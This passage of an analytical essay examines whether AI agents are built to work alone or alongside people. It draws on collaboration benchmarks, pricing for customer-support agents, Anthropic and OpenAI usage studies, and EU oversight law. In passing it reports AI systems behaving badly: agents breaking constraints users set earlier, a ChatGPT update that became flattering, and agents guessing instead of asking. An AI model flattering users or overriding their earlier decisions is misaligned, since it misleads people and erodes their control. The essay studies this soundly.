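GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than Kimi K3 on the solo tasks but far worse on collaboration. Collaboration scores also depended on the scaffold, the agent program that runs the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 53.5% in Claude Code but 14.6% in Terminus-2, so it is risky to treat collaboration as a fixed trait of a model.

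Liu and colleagues report that 91.0% of the successful collaborative runs failed at least one applicable check of the agent's conduct. This figure may make the agents' conduct look worse than it was, because each task has about 16 checklist items on average. If all of them applied and were independent, an agent that passed each one 86% of the time would still fail at least one in 91% of its runs. The overall collaboration score is also strict. An agent passes a situation only if it satisfies every item, and it gets credit for that type of situation only if it passes at least 75% of the time.

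Across the 11 models in Claude Code, agents passed 98.8% of the situations that tested whether they could follow successive changes in requirements. They passed only 54.4% of those that tested whether they still obeyed earlier constraints, and 29.3% of those in which instructions from different turns conflicted. The agents responded well to the latest message but often failed to follow what the user had decided before. For the factory owner, this would mean an agent that changes the delivery date when she asks but breaks the cap she set on the late-delivery penalty an hour earlier.

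The average success rate in Claude Code was 47.4% without a user and 46.8% with a simulated one. The simulated user mostly supplied requirements that the solo agent already had at the start, and had no further expertise or taste to contribute. The similar scores therefore mean that agents could, on average, work about as well when instructions arrived in pieces, and shouldn't be taken as evidence that people add nothing. Many individual runs did change, with 17.9% going from failure to success when a user was involved and 18.5% going from success to failure.

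### Professionals doing their own work

For *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded real people instead of using scripts. Fifty professionals from 40 occupations worked on problems from their own jobs with Claude, and could use other AI tools too. Annotators reviewed 115 hours of screen recordings and labeled what participants did with 692 pieces of AI output. Participants used 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Those in legal work modified 41%, about twice the share in any other field.

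The team then tested whether models could predict those responses. Each model received the recording up to the moment the AI delivered its output, and had to predict whether the person would adopt, modify or reject it. Such predictions could be useful because an agent that expects the owner to reject a clause could ask about it first. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and predicting "adopt" every time scores 0.27. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51 on a smaller set of examples. Both were much worse at predicting rejections than adoptions. When models estimated how satisfied people were with the collaboration, none had a smaller average error than always guessing the most common rating.

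But a collaborator who can't predict which suggestions someone will take may still make excellent ones. Hayati and colleagues also didn't have anyone do the same work without AI, so their study describes how people collaborate with it but can't show whether collaboration improved the result. A high adoption rate doesn't prove that the AI helped, since people sometimes adopt what they should have rejected.

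The recordings reveal a weakness in measures that rely on chat logs. One architect asked Claude for a floor plan, then rebuilt the walls in a separate design program, keeping the zoning but correcting the lobby and storage areas. A chat log would include the request and the plan but not the corrections. Models became worse at recognizing that a person had rejected something when Hayati and colleagues gave them only the chat. A company that trained its models on chat logs could therefore mistake the lack of an objection in the chat for approval.

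Li and Nakahara (2026) address the problem of adoption in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*. Their framework for designing charts uses logs to separate justified from blind acceptance by checking whether each accepted proposal was good. A team counts as complementary only if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. The researchers have tried these measures only on a simulated analyst, whose expertise and trust they could set in advance. The team beat both solo results in 34.7% of the combinations they tested, all with low-expertise analysts. When they changed the weights of readability and scale in the quality score, that share rose to 67%. Whether a team outperforms its members can thus depend on how the evaluator defines quality.

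Their simulation checks whether the measures work, so it isn't evidence of how real analysts behave. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar concern about simulated people in general, who probably show too little fatigue, bias and emotion. Some testing environments, such as Collaborative Gym, let agents work with either real or simulated people. Collaborative Gym scores both the process and the result, though Hayati and colleagues note that it covers only three predefined tasks.

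### Do solo tests steer development?

The claim that benchmarks direct research is plausible, but neither position paper tests it. Kulveit and colleagues support it mainly by citing a 2015 paper on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. AI companies do pay attention to scores. For example, OpenAI recommended its "keep going" instructions for GPT-4.1 partly because they raised the model's score on a version of SWE-bench, which tests AI alone. The benchmark therefore influenced OpenAI's advice to developers, which favored working without interruption, but this doesn't show that benchmark scores determined how OpenAI trained the model.

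Benchmarks and training may also resemble each other because they have a common cause. METR notes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on the same kind of automatic scoring as many benchmarks. Reflection removed ambiguous tasks from Beam's training to keep noise out of the rewards, and it would have had reason to do so even without a public leaderboard. If automatic checks are popular simply because they are cheap and reliable, publishing a team benchmark wouldn't change training much unless developers also had an affordable way to reward good teamwork.

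In the *REALCLI* scores, models that do better alone also tend to collaborate better, which is rough evidence against a trade-off between the two abilities. Across the 11 models, the correlation between solo success and the collaboration score is about 0.65 in Claude Code and 0.41 in Terminus-2, and it is weaker but positive in Codex, OpenAI's agent program. Eleven models are too few to be confident, and the most capable ones may be better at everything because their makers spent more on them. Training on solo tasks could also make a given model worse at collaborating, and testing that would require comparing versions from before and after the training. Even so, these scores suggest that solo training is more likely to neglect collaboration than to damage it.

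Defenders of solo tests can reply that the tests measure only ability, which people are free to use as they like. An AI that can draft a sound contract alone can also draft one for the owner to revise. METR doesn't claim that a longer horizon means people should hand over more work, and anyone planning to leave an agent unattended needs to know how it performs without help. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this but object that the field treats the solo question as the only one worth asking.

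In public, though, people rarely treat time horizons as a neutral measure of ability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply, or say outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Solo scores also leave out information that a customer might want. Someone choosing between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 for use in Claude Code would see solo results two percentage points apart. Without a team test, she couldn't know that one scored almost three times as high on collaboration, so she would have no reason to pay more for it.

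## What product makers and their customers are paid to prefer

Benchmarks that test a model alone don't measure how well it works with people, but a company that had this information might still choose the product that replaces its staff. Wages are a large cost, and savings on wages are easier to find in the accounts than better decisions. If customers pay more for automation, developers have a reason to train for it even when the training algorithm favors neither replacing human judgment nor augmenting it.

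### Why companies might automate too much

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson argues that workers have bargaining power because much of what a company needs to know is in their heads, and they take it with them if they leave. This earns them higher pay and a say in decisions. Once a machine can do their work, the company can own that knowledge, copy it and do without them. Some of the owner's gain from automation is therefore income the workers lose.

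Brynjolfsson adds practical reasons. Researchers who copy a human skill know in advance that the task is possible. Managers can swap a machine into one step of a process and measure the difference without redesigning the business. Taxes also matter, since in 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. If two companies each make $1 billion in profit, the one with a thousand employees generates far more tax than the one with none, because the employees' pay is also taxed.

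The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have modeled this kind of argument formally. Automation displaces people from existing tasks, while innovation that creates new tasks for people brings them back into work. The mix of the two depends on which is more profitable, an idea economists call directed technical change. The market can produce too much automation when a worker's wage is higher than the value of her time elsewhere. Suppose an hour of work costs a company $30 and a machine can do the same work for $27. The company saves $3 by automating. But if the worker's time is worth only $20 in her next best job, society spends $27 to free up labor worth $20.

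Brynjolfsson believes augmentation creates more value in the long run. He points out that 60% of people work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940, and that Amazon changed bookselling by reinventing the bookstore, which replacing cashiers with robots would not have done. He argues that companies may still pass up augmentation because cutting costs is easier than building new markets, and because a company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor. This is a plausible explanation of managers' and investors' choices, but it doesn't show that anyone has changed how a language model is trained. Kulveit and colleagues note that economic models of innovation seldom examine the specific mechanisms, such as leaderboards and publication norms, that direct AI research.

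### When automating one job helps other workers

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *Do we want less automation?* that automation and augmentation "are not polar opposites," because automating one task can augment workers elsewhere. Their Brookings paper gives London's taxi drivers as an example and models how this works.

In the model, every unit of output requires a skilled task and an ordinary one, and each worker has two hours. Before AI, companies hire only skilled workers, who do both tasks. AI then takes over the skilled task, and anyone can do the ordinary one. Workers' total income can rise to

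2α(1 − β)(1 − c)

where α is the total number of workers for each skilled one, β is the share of output lost by splitting up the two tasks, and c is the cost of the AI per unit of output. Suppose α is 3, β is 0.3 and c is 0.4. The total is then 2.52, or 0.84 per worker. Before AI, the skilled worker could earn up to 1, and if other jobs pay 0.3 an hour, the other two workers earned 0.6 each. The skilled worker may lose, but the other two gain and total income goes up.

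In one call center, an AI that suggested what technical support staff should say substantially helped the newest and least productive workers but did little or nothing for the best ones. On eBay, machine translation did the work of a translator and raised sellers' exports by 17.5%. Personal computers grew out of Engelbart's work on augmentation, but they mostly helped well-educated workers and displaced clerks and bookkeepers. Agrawal and his coauthors therefore want engineers to ask whose skills a tool affects, and to worry less about whether it automates or augments.

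They acknowledge that they have shown only that this is plausible, and that AI's owners might capture the gains. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, is less hopeful about equality. The Harvard Crimson reports that he told the Harvard forum he expects AI to widen the gap between workers because the people adopting it tend to be higher-paid.

The reply is strong on wages and jobs, but a worker's pay can rise even if they make fewer decisions. A new call-center employee who reads out the AI's suggestions may become more productive without exercising much judgment. Evidence that automation spreads income therefore doesn't settle whether AI products leave decisions to the people who use them.

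### What a seller earns from one support ticket

Suppose the factory owner also sells spare parts online and uses an AI agent to answer customers. A customer with two open orders asks, "Where is my order?" The agent can guess which one he means, ask him, or pass the conversation to an employee.

Several companies sell agents for this work and charge by result. Intercom charges $0.99 per "outcome" for its agent, Fin. It also sells Copilot, an assistant for human support staff, at $35 per user per month. Zendesk, a competitor, also charges for automated resolutions, starting at $1.50, according to IDC's *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents*. Because both companies sell these agents, their own pages are good evidence of their prices but weaker evidence of how well the agents work.

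The definition of an outcome determines which behavior pays. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, sets out Intercom's billing rules, which would apply to the spare-parts customer like this:

| What happens | Fee |
|---|---|
| Fin answers and the customer says thanks | $0.99 |
| Fin answers and the customer leaves without a word | $0.99 |
| Fin asks which order he means and he never replies | $0 |
| Fin asks, he replies, and Fin's answer satisfies him | $0.99 |
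| He asks for a person, and Fin passes him on | $0 |
| Fin hands him to an employee at the end of a procedure the owner set up | $0.99 |

Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the fee as due only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Sher gives rules under which the fee is also due when the customer doesn't reply to the answer.

This creates a small bias toward guessing. Suppose Fin guesses the right order 70% of the time, and 40% of the customers who get a wrong answer give up without complaining. Intercom can then bill for 82% of the guesses, though only 70% of the customers got help. Suppose also that when Fin asks first, everyone who replies gets the right answer. Asking then helps more customers than guessing if more than 70% of them reply, but it earns Intercom more only if more than 82% do. If 75% reply, guessing earns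 Intercom more even though asking would help more customers.

Other rules reduce the bias. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It also charges for handoffs the owner has planned, so it doesn't lose money every time a person gets involved. And because the owner pays by outcome, she doesn't pay for failed attempts, as she would if she paid for computing time. For a question about a delivery date, she and her customer probably both want an immediate answer without involving a person.

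Intercom charges $35 a month for each employee who uses Copilot, whoever resolves the ticket, so it has a reason to make an assistant that employees want to keep. But this price doesn't reward better decisions either, because Intercom earns the same amount whether employees review Copilot's suggestions or paste them all in unread.

A company that sells both products can still earn more from automation. Suppose the owner has 2,000 support conversations a month and five employees, each with Copilot and a $29 seat in Intercom's software. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Fin resolved 67% of conversations on average. At that rate, Intercom earns about $1,327 a month from Fin and $320 from the employees' seats and Copilot, and each employee handles 132 conversations. If Fin improves enough to take over one employee's share, Intercom gains about $131 in outcome fees and loses $64 when the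 owner cancels that employee's seat and Copilot.

### From the bill to the model

Intercom comes closest to a documented link between revenue and training, because it trains its model on something close to what it bills for. According to VentureBeat, it trained Fin Apex 1.0, the model behind Fin, with reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes." Its Intercom AI group lists GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, among its methods.

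Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* leads with the share of issues the model resolves. One large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% when it switched to Apex. The announcement also describes a "flywheel" in which Intercom uses evaluations built from its own customer service data to keep training better models.

But the billing rules may not have shaped the reward. Intercom hasn't published the formula, and a company that charged a flat fee would also want to resolve its customers' problems. It matters a lot whether training counts a customer who leaves silently as a success, as billing does. VentureBeat reports that the training covered how to tell a customer whose issue is resolved from one who is still frustrated, which suggests that Intercom didn't just reward silence.

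The current model, Apex 2.0, also appears to ask questions. Intercom's *Fin's CX Model Suite* advertises that it "asks for clarification instead of guessing" and hands off questions it can't answer. It also reports that Apex 2.0 achieves 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0. This measure is stricter than the one Intercom bills by because it excludes customers who just leave. These are a seller's statements about its own product, but they show that a company paid per resolution can see commercial value in questions and handoffs.

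For general-purpose models, the link from revenue to training is mostly inferred. Intercom has compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic on measures including customer satisfaction and how many conversations they resolve, and both developers use Intercom as a showcase customer. This gives them a reason to make models that resolve more conversations without a human agent, but it doesn't show that either developer changed a training reward to win Intercom's business.

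OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The episode shows that signals from a live product can change a model's behavior within one update. But these signals were ratings rather than sales, and making the model too agreeable is a different fault from making it work alone too much.

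Usage-based pricing could also favor automation. Developers charge businesses for the text a model processes and generates, so an agent that works for hours brings in more money than one that stops and waits for an answer. But an agent also generates more text when it guesses wrong and starts again, and customers can switch to a model that wastes less. Without evidence of how developers weigh these effects, we can infer little from prices alone about how they train models.

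### What AI companies say they are building toward

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines the technology it aims for as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition measures success by what AI can do in place of people. But the charter's stated purpose is for that technology to benefit everyone, and it doesn't specify how people and AI should divide the work.

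The documents that describe how models should behave are more favorable to human judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user. This is essentially the comparison in the contract example, where the model should ask the user when c is less than (1 − p)r.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. The test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills should get a different kind of help. The factory owner could therefore delegate a routine contract, but Claude should not let her drift into delegating decisions she would want to keep.

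The same constitution recognizes that involving people can slow work down. On long autonomous tasks, it encourages Claude to look for ways to avoid waiting, such as by asking a question and continuing with other work, but also to pause before actions that could do lasting damage. It describes Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success but says Anthropic doesn't want Claude to value that success for its own sake.

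Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so it is more direct evidence of training goals than a price list is. But a principle about reliance has an effect only if the rewards and training examples reflect it. When Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's standard reward model, it neither rewarded nor penalized replies that took decisions away from users. That is better than a bias toward such replies, but it falls short of the constitution's aims.

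In September 2026, McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said his team wants to test whether the company can "operationalize directed technical change," which means deliberately steering its technology toward complementing workers. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said. He also wants to help Anthropic see where its decisions trade public benefit against commercial interest. He was describing planned research and didn't announce any change to how Anthropic trains Claude. His uncertainty is a reason for outsiders to be cautious about assuming that Anthropic already steers its technology toward replacing workers.

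### What pushes companies to keep people involved

Mistakes are expensive for the business that uses the AI. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars (600 US dollars) because its website's chatbot had misinformed him about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. If one conversation in a thousand caused a loss of that size, mistakes would add about 60 US cents to the average cost of a conversation, more than half of Fin's fee. The factory owner would have good reason to keep an employee in charge of refunds, even if an AI that handled them alone were cheaper before counting its mistakes.

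Developers face some of this risk too. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, covers software, including AI. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help the owner recover money lost through a badly drafted contract.

Unreliable output also limits how far companies can replace people. Fin's average resolution rate of 67% still left a third of conversations unresolved, and McCrory noted that Claude has not automated all the tasks of any occupation. But this limit is temporary. Fin resolved only 23% of conversations when it launched in 2023, and every improvement weakens this reason for keeping people involved.

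Workers may resist as well. The surveys by Shao and colleagues found that many wanted an equal partnership with AI, but such preferences affect products only when workers have some power over what their employers buy. Hollywood's screenwriters had that power in 2023, when they won a contract after a strike of nearly five months. Under the contract, studios can't require writers to use AI, though a writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees. Their success fits Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power, but that power is a limited safeguard because workers whom AI can already replace have less of it.

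The law sometimes requires a role for people, regardless of what anyone prefers. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it.

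Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as toys and elevators.

The duty would probably not apply to the owner's supply contract or her spare-parts customers, because neither use is on the Act's high-risk list. Where it does apply, it requires only that a person be able to intervene, not that the person make the substantive choices. Someone assigned to oversee an employer's hiring system could accept almost every recommendation, much as Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its permission prompts. Article 14 gives developers a reason to build override buttons and clearer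 explanations, but a model trained entirely to work alone could still comply if the software around it let a person step in.

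## How people and firms divide work with AI in practice

Most of the public evidence on how people use AI products comes from Anthropic, which has Claude sort large samples of real conversations into categories. Its researchers see only the totals. This protects users' privacy, but it means nobody can reread the conversations behind a surprising number.

### Sorting conversations into automation and augmentation

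Since the first edition of its Economic Index in February 2025, Anthropic has sorted conversations into five patterns, and it counts two of them, directive and feedback loop, as automation. In a directive conversation, a factory owner asks for a supply contract and accepts Claude's draft. In a feedback loop, she runs a script Claude wrote for late orders, pastes in the error message, and repeats this until the script works.

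The other patterns count as augmentation. She might refine the contract with Claude over several drafts (task iteration), ask what a late-delivery clause usually covers (learning), or have Claude check a contract she wrote herself (validation).

Anthropic has published these totals for the Claude chatbot. The last two rows add up to less than 100%, presumably because some conversations fit none of the patterns.

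| Edition | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 43% | 57% |
| September 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| January 2026 | 45% | 52% |

The latest edition that Anthropic lists, from June 2026, has no new overall split in its main text.

Directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% between the first two rows of the table, but automation as a whole rose by only about 6 points, so feedback loops, the other kind of automation, must have fallen by about 6 points. A better model could cause this shift from feedback loops to directive conversations without any change in what users want. If the late-orders script works the first time, the owner has no error message to paste in, and her conversation counts as directive instead of as a feedback loop.

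Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) covered the January figures more favorably, reporting that AI is mostly helping people do their jobs. Augmentation led by seven points, which is weak support for "mostly," especially since the result depends on which patterns of use Anthropic counts as augmentation.

In its June edition, Anthropic classifies a user's request to make an edited email more casual as a feedback loop, which counts as automation, while the factory owner's very similar changes to her contract count as augmentation. Feedback loops made up about 10% of conversations in September 2025. If all of them counted as augmentation, automation would go from leading 49% to 47% to trailing 39% to 57%. Some feedback loops, such as pasting in error messages, involve very little judgment, so the best figure probably lies in between.

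The chatbot's totals can also change because people switch products. Suppose 50 of the chatbot's 100 users delegate, and ten of those 50 move to Claude Code. The chatbot's automation share falls from 50% to 44%, although nobody has changed how they work. Such switching may have contributed to the drop between September and January, because Claude Code was growing fast. Anthropic writes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

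A single label per conversation can hide the possibility that the AI and the person both do more. The June edition matched work conversations to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. In the best-paid third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic considers this closer to augmenting labor than to displacing it. More turns could also mean more corrections, but even then the users stayed involved.

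### Who plans and who executes

Counting decisions comes closer to measuring judgment than counting conversations. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to Claude or the user. The sessions came from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

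On average, Claude Code's users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Planning here is nearly the same as human judgment, so they seem to keep most of the judgment and delegate most of the labor. Such a session could still count as automated, because a user can make the planning decisions in one careful prompt.

Users' shares of planning and execution decisions need to be reported separately. Suppose a session contains 10 planning decisions and 30 execution decisions. A user with the average shares, 70% of planning and 20% of execution, makes 7 planning decisions and 6 execution decisions, or 13 out of 40. It would be correct to report that the AI makes about two thirds of the decisions, but 24 of its 27 decisions would be about execution, such as choices of file names and commands.

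The 70% figure probably overstates the user's share of planning decisions, though, because the classifier can count only the decisions it detects. If Claude sorts the owner's late orders by shipping date without mentioning it, the classifier might record a choice about code, or no choice at all, although the owner would say that defining "late" was her decision. The count also gives every decision the same weight, so a user who makes seven small planning decisions while Claude makes the three important ones still scores 70%.

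People who knew more about their task delegated more of the work. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the specific task, so an accountant who has never used Python can still count as an expert if she specifies exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. Someone who gives the AI little input may therefore have stopped thinking about the work, or may have thought it through well at the start.

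The experts also got better results. Novice sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, while sessions rated intermediate or higher did so 28% to 33% of the time. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up before any code was written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, which rules out differences in those two factors as explanations.

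Part of the gap may come from how expertise and success were measured. One sign of expertise was what users asked Claude to verify, and one sign of verified success was passing tests. Someone who tells Claude to run the tests therefore looks both more expert and more successful, even if her code is no better than a novice's. The gap is smaller under the looser measure, at least partial success, with rates of 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the others.

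### Approving less and interrupting more

Users also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes this for Claude Code as of last winter, when the product asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

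Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is everything Claude does between one prompt and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance, so they rarely need to stop Claude, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

That seems plausible, but 9% of turns is still a small share. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent, a new user would interrupt at least once in 19% of sessions and an experienced user in 31%. In the other sessions, experienced users may have been watching the whole time or reading the finished code afterward, but the interruption rate can't distinguish either from inattention.

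The experienced group is also unusual. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day. People who disliked handing work to an agent had probably quit or cut back long before reaching 750 sessions, so some of the rise may reflect who stayed.

Very long stretches of independent work remained rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turn length nearly doubled only at the 99.9th percentile (the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds), rising from under 25 minutes in early autumn to over 45 minutes in January before declining somewhat.

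Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic sampled 500,000 turns that had ended and grouped the common reasons why Claude stopped:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
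| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The model that drafted two exit clauses and let the factory owner pick did something close to offering a choice between approaches. Anthropic also says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. This direct statement about training from a leading developer is some evidence against the view that developers train models only to continue on their own.

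Claude may not be asking the right questions, however. The most common reason people gave for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Some of those interruptions presumably answered questions that Claude should have asked. Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that features such as plan review affect the figures.

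In Anthropic's September 2025 figures, 77% of transcripts from the programming interface that businesses use to build their own software on Claude were automated. In the February 2026 study, 73% of the actions Claude took through that interface seemed to have a human in the loop in some way. Both figures could be right, since someone can delegate a whole task and still be there to approve the result. The units also differ, because a single long programming job contributes one transcript but perhaps hundreds of actions.

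The 73% is also an upper limit. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for instance when the agent was only moderating a message that a person had written. However, an agent that seems to work alone might pass its output to an employee whom Anthropic can't see.

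People were involved through the interface in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds of them. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, which helps explain why people are willing to let AI act without approving each step, although those actions might include sending an email to a customer.

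### When agents outnumber the staff

Anthropic's employees delegate more to AI than almost anyone. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and more than half thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of their study, gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research organization.

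An hour of agent work can't be equated with an hour of human work, because one employee can run many agents at once and discard most of the output. The study has better evidence on output. It compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and found that adopters added much more code afterward. Colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. But the researchers acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random, and an engineer might well start using agents just as a big project begins.

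Agents produce too much for people to check everything. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports the study's estimates of how long it would take to read what one person's agents write in a week. The estimates are 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of that output. The engineer still decides what to look at, but any choice an agent makes in the rest stands unless a test, another agent or a colleague catches it.

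Employees have responded by spending more time managing their agents. The share of their interactive sessions that went to "meta-work," such as writing instructions for groups of agents or having one agent review another, rose from 10% to 22%. Some built an agent to sort the requests from their other agents. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. According to Hochstein, the agents can't tell when an interruption is worthwhile because they have a poor idea of what the engineer is doing.

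Running many agents at once changes the comparison between asking and guessing. Answering one agent's question takes a minute, but when ten agents are running, it also interrupts the person's work on the other nine jobs. That raises c, the burden of answering in the contract example, so the agents should ask less often. A company running many agents will therefore have a good reason to want fewer questions, but its staff will also have less attention left to notice wrong guesses.

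Some human work grew. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Among technical staff who manage nobody, the rise was 16%, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reads as a sign that people are spending more time on coordination and decisions. But the company also grew, which tends to increase meetings anyway. A product design team that used to write short pieces of text for Claude's website handed that job to AI in the spring and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude, which takes a different kind of judgment.

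The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of technical employees fell from 21% to 14%. Hiring managers said they now look more for autonomy and judgment than for technical knowledge or the ability to carry out a plan. If the work that agents leave for people requires judgment, then people who have it are more valuable, but fewer beginners get the jobs where they would have developed it.

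Anthropic may be a poor guide to other companies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) cites a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, since Anthropic was expected to list its shares soon. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from the news that agents do most of its work. One employee also described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything, so the six-to-one ratio reflects company policy as well as employees' own preferences.

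### Fifty-eight customers

Anthropic put similar questions to its business customers in November 2026. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes 66 interviews at 58 American companies, including hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers. Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so proportions from the interviews don't represent the economy as a whole.

Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two thirds of the companies studied were hiring less because of AI, while only two described anyone losing a job because their position was eliminated. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more, mainly to introduce the AI tools. Faisal adds that the cuts affected contractors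 first, especially those abroad.

One company used an agent to check documents against its approval rules, and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. This is automation, although people still had to write the rules, and the remaining reviewers presumably handle the documents that the rules don't fit.

Another company decided it could manage without junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. This replaces the analysts but augments the executives, who can follow up a hunch in minutes instead of waiting for a report. The executives may also be making worse decisions without knowing it, because they have nobody to defend their queries to. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing queries and having to defend them.

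Anthropic also heard that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it, much as Engelbart had urged. But reorganizing can either give the remaining people more decisions to make or leave fewer people making them. Based on the hiring figures, much of it seems to have left fewer people making decisions.

Anthropic interviewed its own satisfied customers, so the sample doesn't include companies that tried Claude and gave up on it. This may make the product look better than it is. However, Anthropic has an interest in calming fears about jobs, so it is unlikely to have invented the finding that two thirds of these customers are hiring less.

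### Evidence from other developers and from researchers

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, classed 49% of messages as "asking," in which the user wanted information or advice. Another 40% were "doing," in which the user wanted a finished piece of work such as a draft or code, and 11% were "expressing," which contained no request. Among messages about work, 56% were "doing."

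Doing and asking do not correspond well to automation and augmentation. Much of the doing was writing, and in about two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, so they had already decided what to say. Someone who asks for advice may be handing over the decision itself, as Sharma and colleagues found in conversations about relationships. The ChatGPT study also covers only consumer accounts and predates the spread of long-running agents.

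*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) provides the best evidence that doesn't come from an AI vendor. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners about agents in business use and studied 20 deployments in detail. They found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Developers kept their agents simple because they couldn't otherwise make them reliable enough.

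These businesses kept people involved even though, according to the hypothesis, the models they used had been trained to work alone. The people building the products could override whatever training favored. But they kept people involved for the sake of reliability, and that reason weakens as models improve. The survey is from 2025, and many of those teams have probably given their systems more autonomy since then.

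Anthropic's autonomy study cites two other papers that broadly agree with its results. Sarkar (2025) found that experienced developers are more likely than others to accept code written by an agent, which matches the rise in automatic approval. Yang and colleagues (2025) examined usage data from Perplexity, an AI search company, and found that people mostly used it for productivity and learning. The use for learning shows that some people turn to AI to improve their own abilities.

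### Why people delegate

People could delegate more to AI because of changes in model training, product design, the tasks they bring, their trust in the AI, or the AI's capabilities. Usage records show the combined effect of these factors, and some are easier to separate in the records than others.

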